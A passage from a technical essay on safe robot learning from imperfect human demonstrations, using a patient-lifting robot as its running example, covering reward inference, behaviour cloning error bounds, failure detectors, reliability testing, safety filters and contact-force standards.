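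Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. Suppose the true explanation is that the nurse wants to protect the patient's back and is fairly good at it. The reverse explanation is that the nurse wants to injure the patient and is so bad at it that every attempt helps. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions in a computer program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Other explanations are even simpler, such as that the nurse wants nothing and happens to lift this way, or that the nurse wants only to perform exactly the actions they perform.

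Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it, in any reasonable programming language. They prove that these degenerate explanations are among the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is considerably more complicated, because it must specify in detail how each bias works.

The theorem applies to any demonstrator, but only to a robot that assumes nothing about the planner beyond simplicity. Using the exponential model with a positive β means assuming that people tend to choose what they want, which rules out the reversed nurse. If the robot could consider negative values of β, the true weights with β = 1 would fit a single choice exactly as well as the reversed weights with β = −1. The demonstrations can't establish that β is positive, so somebody has to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann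 call this a normative assumption. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

### Remedies and their record

One remedy is to estimate β for each person. The robot can't separate β from the scale of the weights using the nurse's lifts alone, so it needs a task whose reward it already knows. Trinh and colleagues suggest calibrating β on such a task before the demonstrations but haven't tested this. For example, a nurse could steer the arm to marked targets while the robot records how often the nurse misses. The estimate might not carry over to lifting a patient. A single β also can't describe somebody who attends to the cup but forgets the laptop, so Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β.

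A robot can also compare several people's demonstrations. *REALM* (2026) describes earlier work that treats each person's actions as a mixture of the best action and a random guess, and estimates the proportions using only a record of who gave which demonstration. This improved the learned policies, and *REALM* applies the idea to language models. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's overall skill and how likely each action is to be good. Both approaches need demonstrators who differ in skill. If every nurse on the ward misjudges the arm's momentum in the same way, these methods will treat the shared mistake as skilled behavior.

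A robot could instead drop the assumption that people try to do as well as possible. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) builds on the idea that people often aim for what is good enough. On human demonstrations of the spacecraft game, its method clearly outperformed all the others tested, which seemed unable to learn from those demonstrations. In most of the simulated tasks, it also tended to do better than the others as the demonstrations got worse. These results measure the policy's performance but don't provide a bound on its loss.

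Attempts to learn biases have a weaker record. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn them from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues say the benefit over the exponential model was very limited. Their own simulations suggest a more modest aim, because a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed the exponential model. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness was better than none. But they didn't test real people, who have several biases at once.

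People's behaviour also changes as they learn. A nurse who has never used the joystick will improve over the first dozen lifts, but the usual calculation assumes that the nurse's behaviour stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on learning people's biases also makes this assumption, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. Until such methods are ready for real robots, letting the nurse practise before recording starts would reduce the problem.

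Combining demonstrations with other feedback seems to me the most promising approach, because different kinds of feedback fail in different ways. If the nurse watches two recorded lifts and picks the better one, the robot knows exactly which options the nurse had, and the nurse's skill with a joystick doesn't matter. In the joystick example, one lift made the robot 96% sure that bending was good. If the nurse then prefers a recorded lift with 1 unit of bending to one with 4, the probability falls to 54%. A second such comparison brings it down to 6%. The conflict between the demonstration and the comparisons also shows the engineers that at least one of their models of the nurse is wrong.

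There is still little evidence for this remedy. Skalse and Abate recommend combining sources of data, but Freedman and colleagues tested wrong lists only on learning from demonstrations. Comparisons also have biases. For example, a rushed nurse may also prefer the quick lift when comparing videos.

The robot can calculate its bound under several demonstrator models and report the highest. After one slow lift and two quick ones, β = 1 gives a VaR of 1 for always lifting quickly and β = 10 gives 0, so the robot would report 1. This requires only more computing time, but it protects the patient only if one of the models is close to how the nurse behaves.

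## Robots that copy behaviour without inferring an objective

A robot that learns by behaviour cloning needs no demonstrator model, because it never infers what the nurse wants. It therefore can't wrongly infer from a rushed demonstration that the nurse doesn't care about the patient's back, although it will copy the nurse's hurried movements. Many of the most capable general-purpose robots of 2026 learn mainly by copying and contain no explicit reward function.

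### How the leading systems learn

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one such system, made by the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion parameters. Its inputs are recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt, and its output is the next 50 motor commands. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then predicts again. Training approximately maximises

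$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\big]$$

where a is a recorded sequence of commands, o is what the robot had recently observed and C is the prompt. The formula rewards the network for giving the recorded commands a high probability, whatever those commands led to.

An objective still enters through the prompt. The training data includes clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models that had learned single tasks by reinforcement learning. A network that simply copied all of this would behave like an average of the good and bad attempts. So people score the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and these labels go into the prompt along with the speed. In use, the robot always gets a prompt for quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than 85% of the recordings. In a shirt-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings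 kept improving the model that had these labels, but could make a model without them worse.

The quality score partly replaces a reward function, but it combines everything the person cares about into one number. A nurse who gave a lift 5 out of 5 might have liked the straight spine or the short time. This is the same ambiguity as before, but the robot can no longer represent it with two sets of weights.

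Other companies use different mixtures. Google DeepMind pairs a model that produces movements with a second one that plans the steps, talks to people and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A smaller version typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, trained its Helix 2.5 model first on recordings of people's everyday activities and then on data for particular household tasks. Such robots don't rely only on copying, though. In the previous version, Helix 02, the low-level controller learned entirely in simulation (Figure, *Introducing Helix 02*).

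Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets a company fine-tune a model on its own data and run it on its own robots. A hospital could in principle upload data from a nurse's lifts and get back a policy, but no reward function that anyone could inspect.

### What they achieve in unfamiliar rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, where it followed instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it has seen, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time on a type of robot for which the company had collected no laundry data. Ten experienced operators, who controlled that robot remotely and were trying the task on it for the first time, succeeded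 80.6% of the time.

π0.7 also did better than its predecessors when an instruction contradicted a habit in the data, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. This is some progress on the shortcuts that led π0 and π0.5 to choose a task by camera angle. Ai and colleagues warn, however, that their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are really new to the robot.

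Figure ran a larger test in September 2026, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 blinded trials, or 56%. A model with the same task data but without the recordings of people succeeded in 9%. The business news site 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the homes and objects were new to the robot but the three tasks were not. It also reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without any safety intervention by a person.

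That rule is sensible for measuring success, but a crooked towel and a robot that somebody had to stop count the same in the 56%, so the figure doesn't show how often the robot was dangerous. Such reporting is typical of the field. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) observes that benchmarks for general-purpose policies focus on unfamiliar conditions rather than on safety, speed or repeatability. For example, *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) collects 20 remote-controlled demonstrations for each task, trains one policy on all of them, and reports the success rate and how much of each task the robot completed.

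### How small errors grow

Suppose the lifting robot, which copies a nurse's actions, puts its arm a centimetre too low. The nurse never held the patient from there, so the robot has no demonstrated action to copy. Its next error is likely to be larger, taking it further from anything the nurse did.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Say the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the kinds of states the demonstrator visited. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the robot so lost that every later action is wrong too. A task of T steps offers T chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil at most T steps, so

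$$\text{expected wrong actions}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. The expected number of mistakes is about 4.9 if mistakes are permanent and 0.1 if the robot recovers at once. Tripling the length of the task multiplies the bound by nine.

One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in the states it reaches. The robot then learns to correct its own mistakes. Its total error grows linearly with the number of steps, T, if it can easily recover from a single wrong action. But the robot has to make the mistakes first, so a nurse would need to teach it with a dummy instead of a patient.

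### Two revisions of the bound

The square of the task length turns out to be too pessimistic in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, as most modern systems roughly do. A policy that would go wrong anywhere in a recording gives that whole recording a lower probability, so training limits the chance of any departure during the task. Ignoring constants, the copy's return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

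$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and R is the largest possible total reward. With a million policies and 100 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 14% of R. The task length T doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T.

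The result assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, as nurses' actions do, quadratic growth can return.

Continuous actions are a more basic obstacle, because a network that outputs forces will never match the nurse's force exactly. Every action is slightly wrong, so the number of wrong actions doesn't measure how well the robot copies the nurse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every step enlarges an existing error by 5%, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

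This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. The corrections that keep one environment steady destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the two environments apart, so any smooth, deterministic copy will go badly wrong in at least one of them.

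The theorem applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without further interaction. It requires that the learner does not know how the environment responds to actions, so it does not apply to the lifting robot that infers a reward, which has a model of what its actions do.

Copying can also escape the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues give three ways:

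- The robot can commit to several actions at a time.
- It can use a more complex kind of random policy, such as a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.
- It can learn from demonstrations that are spread over enough different states, provided the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

In one simulation, a simple cloned policy accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. The simulated system settles down if left alone, so doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. π0.7 partly applies all three remedies, since it predicts 50 commands at once, generates them by a method closely related to diffusion, and learns from recordings full of mistakes. When disturbances grow on their own, as in a robot balancing on two legs, only the third remedy has a guarantee.

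| Result | Main conditions | How the error can grow with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | The copy rarely picks a wrong action in demonstrated states | With the square |
| Foster and colleagues, limited total reward | Consistent demonstrator whom the network can represent | Not at all |
| Foster and colleagues, reward at every step | The same | Linearly |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown environment, smooth and deterministic copy | Exponentially, in the worst case |

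The exponential growth in error was proved for specially constructed systems. Foster and colleagues found that errors didn't grow with task length in a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous. A hospital can't tell from the theorems alone which case applies to its robot, so it would have to test the robot on a dummy and measure how its errors change with task length.

### What a small policy loss means for a copy

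The definition of safety as bounded policy loss applies to any policy, including a copied one. The loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{V^{*}(R^*)-V^{\text{nurse}}(R^*)}_{\text{the nurse's own loss}}+\underbrace{V^{\text{nurse}}(R^*)-V^{\pi}(R^*)}_{\text{the copying error}}$$

Foster and colleagues' bound on the copying error holds for every reward function whose total lies between 0 and R. A robot that does what the nurse does will therefore do about as well as the nurse by any such standard. The advantage of copying is that nobody has to know the standard. If the nurse always avoids the patient's drip tube, a good copy will avoid it too, as long as the network's inputs show the tube, even if no engineer thought of a feature for it.

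But the guarantee covers only situations like the demonstrated ones. It doesn't bound the copying error in a ward with higher beds, for example. The nurse's own loss is also unknown, so the robot will copy a habit that hurts patients. R must be large enough to cover the worst harm. If a drop has a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of departing from the nurse's behaviour could add 100 to the average loss.

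Estimating the loss in a new situation requires someone to supply a reward posterior. The VaR bound then applies to the cloned policy as it does to any other. Bayesian IRL could infer the posterior from the nurse's lifts, but the standard method is far too slow when the inputs are camera images.

### A reward posterior for video games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, which avoids the planning that makes Bayesian IRL slow. It learns from people's judgements of which of two recorded attempts is better. The recordings can all be poor, as long as some are worse than others.

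A neural network first learns to compress each video frame into 64 features. It does this partly by learning to rank the recordings and partly through tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame, the action between two frames, or how far apart two frames are in time. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of its features. If Φᵢ lists the feature totals over recording i, the probability of the rankings is

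$$P(\text{rankings}\mid w)=\prod_{j\text{ preferred to }i}\frac{e^{\beta w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w\cdot\Phi_i}+e^{\beta w\cdot\Phi_j}}$$

This calculation requires no planning or access to the game. A random walk over the weights produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours to produce one.

Like the VaR bound, the method evaluates a policy under every sampled set of weights. It reports the 5th percentile of the returns as a cautious estimate of the policy's return. Because this measures return rather than loss, higher is better and the method doesn't need to find the best possible policy.

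With 12 mediocre recordings of each of five Atari games, policies that optimised the average learned reward beat the best recording in every game. The cautious estimates were more mixed:

| Game and policy | Real score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weak player | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider, better player | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
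| Breakout, weak player | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, better player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, optimised for the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, the learned reward seems to have given a little credit for each moment of play, so a player who did nothing for nearly 100,000 steps had the highest average. The 5th percentile revealed this problem in Beam Rider but not in Breakout, where the idle player scored slightly above the weak one. Breakout's best player had by far the lowest estimate, probably because it hit layers of bricks that no recording had reached. Ranking one new recording of each player raised the best player's 5th percentile to 289.1 and lowered the idle player's to −13.5.

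A learned reward is worth having even for a policy that doesn't use one, because it can reveal harm that a success rate misses. In the racing game Enduro, a person recorded one drive that stayed beside the last car and another that rammed as many cars as possible. Both drives scored 0 in the game, but Bayesian REX gave the ramming drive a clearly worse 5th-percentile estimate of return, −214 against −161.

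Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk explores quickly and the rankings are accurate. In their main experiments, the rankings came from the true game scores. Methods for learning a posterior from pixels have advanced since then, but Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method was also tested on Atari games.

Each step would be harder on a real robot. Its features would have to stay meaningful in rooms it has never seen, and measuring the feature totals would require running the policy, including any dangerous parts. The rankings may be easier to obtain, because any two π0.7 recordings of the same task with different quality scores already form a ranked pair, although Ai and colleagues use the scores only as prompts.

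### Detecting failures as they happen

Without a reward posterior, engineers can watch for signs that a run is going wrong. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents a detector called FIDeL, which works in four steps:

1. Encode the expert demonstrations and store them in a memory.
2. Use them to set a threshold for how unusual an observation can be.
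3. While the robot works, score each new observation and mark which parts of the image are unusual.
4. When a score passes the threshold, ask a vision-language model whether the oddity threatens the task. Ignore it if it is harmless, and raise an alarm otherwise.

Other failure detectors score the robot's recent behaviour instead of single observations. For example, the detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a window of recent images and actions.

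The threshold usually comes from conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version. Engineers record successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 50 runs and a target of at most 10% false alarms, the threshold is the 46th score. The highest score of a new successful run is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps around the sorted scores, and 5 of these gaps lie above the threshold. The chance that the new run triggers a false alarm at some point is therefore 5/51, or 9.8%.

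Missed failures have no such limit. The threshold depends only on successful runs, so the detector will miss a failure that looks normal, however many runs the engineers record. To measure the miss rate, they have to let the robot fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports the share of failed runs that a detector flags, the share of successful runs it does not flag, and how far into the run the first alarm comes. The timing matters as much as the miss rate, because an alarm that comes after the patient has fallen still counts as a correct detection.

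The limit on false alarms also holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains. A new ward breaks this condition, yet a copied policy most needs a detector there.

A low false-alarm rate can still be too high for a robot that rarely fails. The earlier robot does 20 lifts a day and drops one patient in a thousand. A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would interrupt about two good lifts a day, or about 100 for every real drop, and staff would soon stop taking its alarms seriously. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would need at least 999 successful calibration runs, and the detector would miss more failures because its threshold would be higher.

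What these detectors count as failure also depends on which runs engineers call successful. If some of those lifts got the patient into a chair but strained an old injury, the threshold will accept similar lifts in future. FIDeL's final step explicitly discards anything that doesn't threaten the task, so it could ignore a visitor's hand near the robot's elbow if the hand doesn't threaten the lift.

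### Handing over to a person

Some systems return control to a person before a failure. Brown and colleagues mention two extensions of DAgger that do this when they predict that the robot's action would differ a lot from the demonstrator's. In Gemini Robotics 2, the reasoning model makes part of this decision. According to Parada, Google DeepMind now tests whether that model can predict that a task is impossible, refuse unsafe actions, and ask for human help when it is uncertain. These tests measure something closer to harm than a success rate does, but they depend on the model detecting the danger.

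The robot must also be able to wait safely for the person. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) points out that cutting the power stops a factory arm but makes a humanoid collapse, perhaps onto somebody. Even returning to a neutral standing position can be risky if the robot is holding something or is near people. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens used simulations to work out when a humanoid can stop safely, and built a monitor called PRISM that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to.

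### Estimating reliability from repeated trials

The most direct check is to run the robot many times and count its failures. The trials must resemble the robot's future work, but the check doesn't require a reward function or a theory of how errors compound.

Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 61%, if the trials are independent. They probably aren't, because each of the 30 homes had about 14 trials, and an awkward bedroom affects every trial in it. If each home counted as a single observation, the interval would widen to about 39% to 74%. That is too pessimistic, as the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but it shows that testing in more homes would narrow the interval more than running more trials in each. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* reports that general-purpose policies are usually more sensitive to camera angles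 and starting positions than to lighting and background, so evaluations should perhaps vary those first two as well.

Ruling out rare harm takes far more trials. If a robot completed 420 lifts without a drop, its true drop rate could still be as high as 0.7% at 95% confidence, or about one drop a week at 20 lifts a day. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 lifts without a drop, or 150 days. The VaR calculation needed the same number of samples for α = 0.999, for the same reason. If the robot drops the dummy once during the test, the total rises to about 4,700 lifts.

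The count applies only to the version of the policy that engineers tested. Physical Intelligence plans to keep updating the models behind its service, and each update could change how the robot lifts. A hospital that repeated the full test after every update would never finish testing.

Simulated trials are much cheaper than physical ones, and a simulator can record damage as well as success if its designers model it. Tsai and colleagues cite *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark built for this purpose. Someone still has to decide what counts as damage, and a simulated patient can have only the injuries that the designers modelled.

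## Limits that hold whatever the objective is

Repeated trials can show how often a policy causes harm, but they don't prevent it. Engineers can also give the robot limits that it must not break, however much reward it would gain by breaking them. This is a stricter idea of safety than bounded policy loss, which allows a large enough benefit to make up for any harm.

### Constraints and safe sets

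Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a reward function can discourage behaviour but can't express that something must never happen. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and saving a minute earns a reward of 1. A robot that maximises expected reward will accept a 0.5% chance of a collision to save a minute. A larger penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero.

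A constraint rules out the trade. Each state and action gets a cost C as well as a reward, and the robot looks for the best policy among those that keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\pi}(R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

If costs can't be negative and d is 0, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. If d is above 0, the policy can have some chance of entering one. With a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, d = 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred runs.

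The robot also has to avoid states that inevitably lead to forbidden ones. Suppose its arm is moving towards a bed rail at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The arm needs 25 centimetres to stop, so if it is 10 centimetres from the rail, it will hit the rail even if it brakes immediately. A safe set excludes such states. From every state in the set, the robot can stay in the set forever.

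### A safety filter step by step

A safety filter is a separate component that changes the policy's action when it would take the robot out of the safe set. It doesn't need to know the objective or how the policy was learned. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, build on a common design that uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter picks the action u closest to the policy's own action that satisfies a condition on how fast h changes:

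$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}+\kappa h\ge 0$$

The constant κ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. For example, suppose the arm must stay 20 centimetres from a visitor, so h is the distance in metres minus 0.2, and κ is 1 per second. To keep the arithmetic simple, the arm can change speed instantly. The filter then works as follows:

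1. Measure the distance. It is 0.5 metres, so h is 0.3.
2. Read the policy's action, which is to move towards the visitor at 0.5 metres per second.
3. Check the condition. The left-hand side is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the action fails.
4. Find the closest action that passes, which is to approach at 0.3 metres per second.
5. Carry it out for a fraction of a second, then start again.

When h has fallen to 0.1, the arm may approach at only 0.1 metres per second, and at the edge it has to stop. If the policy had chosen 0.2 metres per second at the start, the filter would not have changed the action.

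This assumes that the visitor stands still. If the visitor walks towards the arm at 0.2 metres per second, the arm may approach at no more than 0.1 metres per second when h is 0.3, and must back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster when h is 0.1. If there is a wall behind the arm, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's model, what its sensors can observe, how fast it can compute and how much force its motors can apply. They recommend building safety into the policy early, because a filter that acts only at the edge of the safe region may intervene abruptly or run out of permitted actions.

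### Limits that somebody has written down

Published standards already set some limits for industrial robots. ISO (2025) revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, to include the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The standard covers two main ways of protecting people from a moving robot: monitoring speed and separation so that the robot can stop before it reaches anyone, and limiting power and force so that contact does little harm.

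The required separation depends on speed. If a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, the two can close a gap of up to 1.3 metres. Compliance with the standard requires following its annex on separation distance, which is normative, but its annex on contact limits is informative and serves only as guidance.

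DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, gives the contact limits that ISO/TS 15066 took over. They include:

| Body region | Force limit when clamped (newtons) | Force limit in a free impact (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none given |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | none given |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
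| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 |

The layout of the workspace should generally prevent any contact with the head. Separate pressure limits apply to edges and corners. They come from a study of 100 people and are set at the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below them. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, notes that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when the specification was published. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, later studies measured limits for impacts directly, and the standards committees have received the results.

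None of this covers the lifting robot, because ISO 10218-2 excludes healthcare, household robots, service robots that the public can approach, and the lifting or transporting of people. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and in mid-2026 ISO listed a new edition of it as a final draft awaiting approval. A standard for self-balancing industrial robots, which would cover humanoids in factories, was still a committee draft, an earlier stage.

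The contact limits would also fit poorly. A 70-kilogram patient weighs about 690 newtons, so the arms must push with more total force than the table allows on any one body region. The patient may also be much frailer than the people in the pain study. Pagliarani and colleagues note that acceptable limits depend on the user, and that sharp tools, heat and electricity need separate criteria.

DGUV recommends measuring contact forces again after a program change, and every update to a learned policy is arguably a program change. When engineers take these measurements, they also can't assume a limit on force or speed will hold unless it is a designated safety function. They therefore can't rely on a learned policy to keep force and speed low, even if it did so in every trial, and have to measure what the robot could do if the policy didn't. The natural solution is to put the limits in a separate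 controller that learning can't change.

People can also write rules for the learner itself. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. The robot learns the task from demonstrations as a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. The algorithm enforces the written safety rules throughout learning, so the finished diagram can't contain a sequence that breaks them. This guarantee covers only the written rules, and the robot must still recognise coral.

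### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Many limits depend on the situation. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a jar of liquid. A spill is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may not be in a factory. Nobody can list every such limit in advance, so the robot has to learn some of them.

Scobee tried having a person watch the robot and intervene when something looked unsafe, but this provides information about a limit only when things are already going badly. He and Shankar Sastry therefore developed a way to infer hard constraints from safe, successful demonstrations. The method assumes that the robot already knows the ordinary reward for the task, and finds the constraints that best explain why people passed up routes that score well on this reward.

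In the two-route example, suppose the robot knows that a red cell costs the same as a white one unless it is forbidden. The route through the red cell then costs 2 and the white route costs 4. Under the exponential model with β = 1, a demonstrator who was free to use either route would take the white one only 12% of the time. If red is forbidden, the demonstrator has to take the white route. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that red is forbidden, seeing the demonstrator take the white route once raises it to 89%, and seeing this three times raises it to 99.8%.

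### SafeQIL

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also assumes a known task reward, but doesn't try to identify the constraints. Its method, SafeQIL, treats a state as probably unsafe if it doesn't resemble the demonstrated states.

A neural network called a discriminator estimates the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations. The less familiar the state (the lower p is), the less the task reward counts and the more a penalty of log p counts. This penalty is −0.7 at p = 0.5 and −4.6 at p = 0.01. SafeQIL also lowers the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state if that value exceeds a bound taken from a similar demonstrated state. This discourages the robot from leaving familiar states in pursuit of a large reward.

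Scoring each step separately lets the robot recover from a mistake. An earlier method multiplied the safety probabilities of all the steps in a run, so a run of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, scored only 37%.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints and with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Costs count safety violations, and the human demonstrators had none:

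| Task | Cost, no constraints | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past hazards | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

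SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92%, but never came close to the zero cost of the human demonstrations. On the two hardest tasks, VICRL restricted the robot so much that it failed. SafeQIL did less badly, but its reward was also negative, so it hardly succeeded either. When the limit was a simple boundary, VICRL was clearly safer than SafeQIL and earned about the same reward.

SafeQIL provides no guarantee about violations. Its proof that undemonstrated actions can't be rated higher than demonstrated ones requires a yes-or-no judgement of whether each state is safe, but the discriminator gives only a probability. The robot also learns partly by acting, so it breaks limits during training.

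### A filter for robots that learn from camera images

The filter of Ahmed and colleagues works with a cloned policy after training has finished. It doesn't need a reward function or a model of how the robot moves. They build its safe set in four steps:

1. Take the positions and orientations of the robot's hand in the demonstrations, and generate many slightly different ones.
2. Score how clearly the hand-mounted camera would see the goal from each. The score falls towards the edge of the image and is zero outside it.
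3. Build a 3D reconstruction of the scene from the demonstration images and render the view from each new position. Pass that view through the policy's own image network and score how closely the result resembles the demonstrations.
4. Multiply the two scores to get h, and discard positions that are too close to the table, too far from the goal or tilted too much.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so their product is never negative and someone has to choose a cut-off for the edge of the set. While the robot works, the filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the hand inside the set.

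Ahmed and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that sorted sweets. With one type of policy, it raised the success rate from 68% to 85% in an uncluttered scene. When they added unfamiliar objects, started the arm in new positions and disturbed it partway through, the policy succeeded 45% of the time on its own and 83% with the filter. The filter raised another policy's success rate from 42% to 84% under the same disturbances.

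The goal is an execution guarantee, which means that the policy achieves its best possible success rate from anywhere in the safe set. The guarantee does not rule out harm, because it places no limit on what happens when the policy fails. The filtered policy still failed about one run in seven in the uncluttered scene, and a robot could break a glass in every failed run and still meet the guarantee.

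The proof also establishes less than the definition requires. It relies on Mitio Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a system stays inside a set if its velocity at the edge never points outwards. This shows that the robot can stay where its camera recognises the goal, but it could hover there forever without finishing. The proof also assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that nothing hides the goal unless it also did so in the demonstrations. A visitor's hand behind the arm might not affect either score.

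### Calibrating a filter for unpredictable people

A filter that keeps its distance from people has to predict how they will move. Gonzales and colleagues add a safety margin λ to the filter's condition to allow for prediction errors. Let B be the left-hand side of the condition calculated from the person's real movement, and B̂ the same quantity calculated from the predicted movement. They define the loss as the part of the error that the margin doesn't cover:

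$$L(\lambda)=\max\big(0,\;|B-\hat B|-\lambda\big)$$

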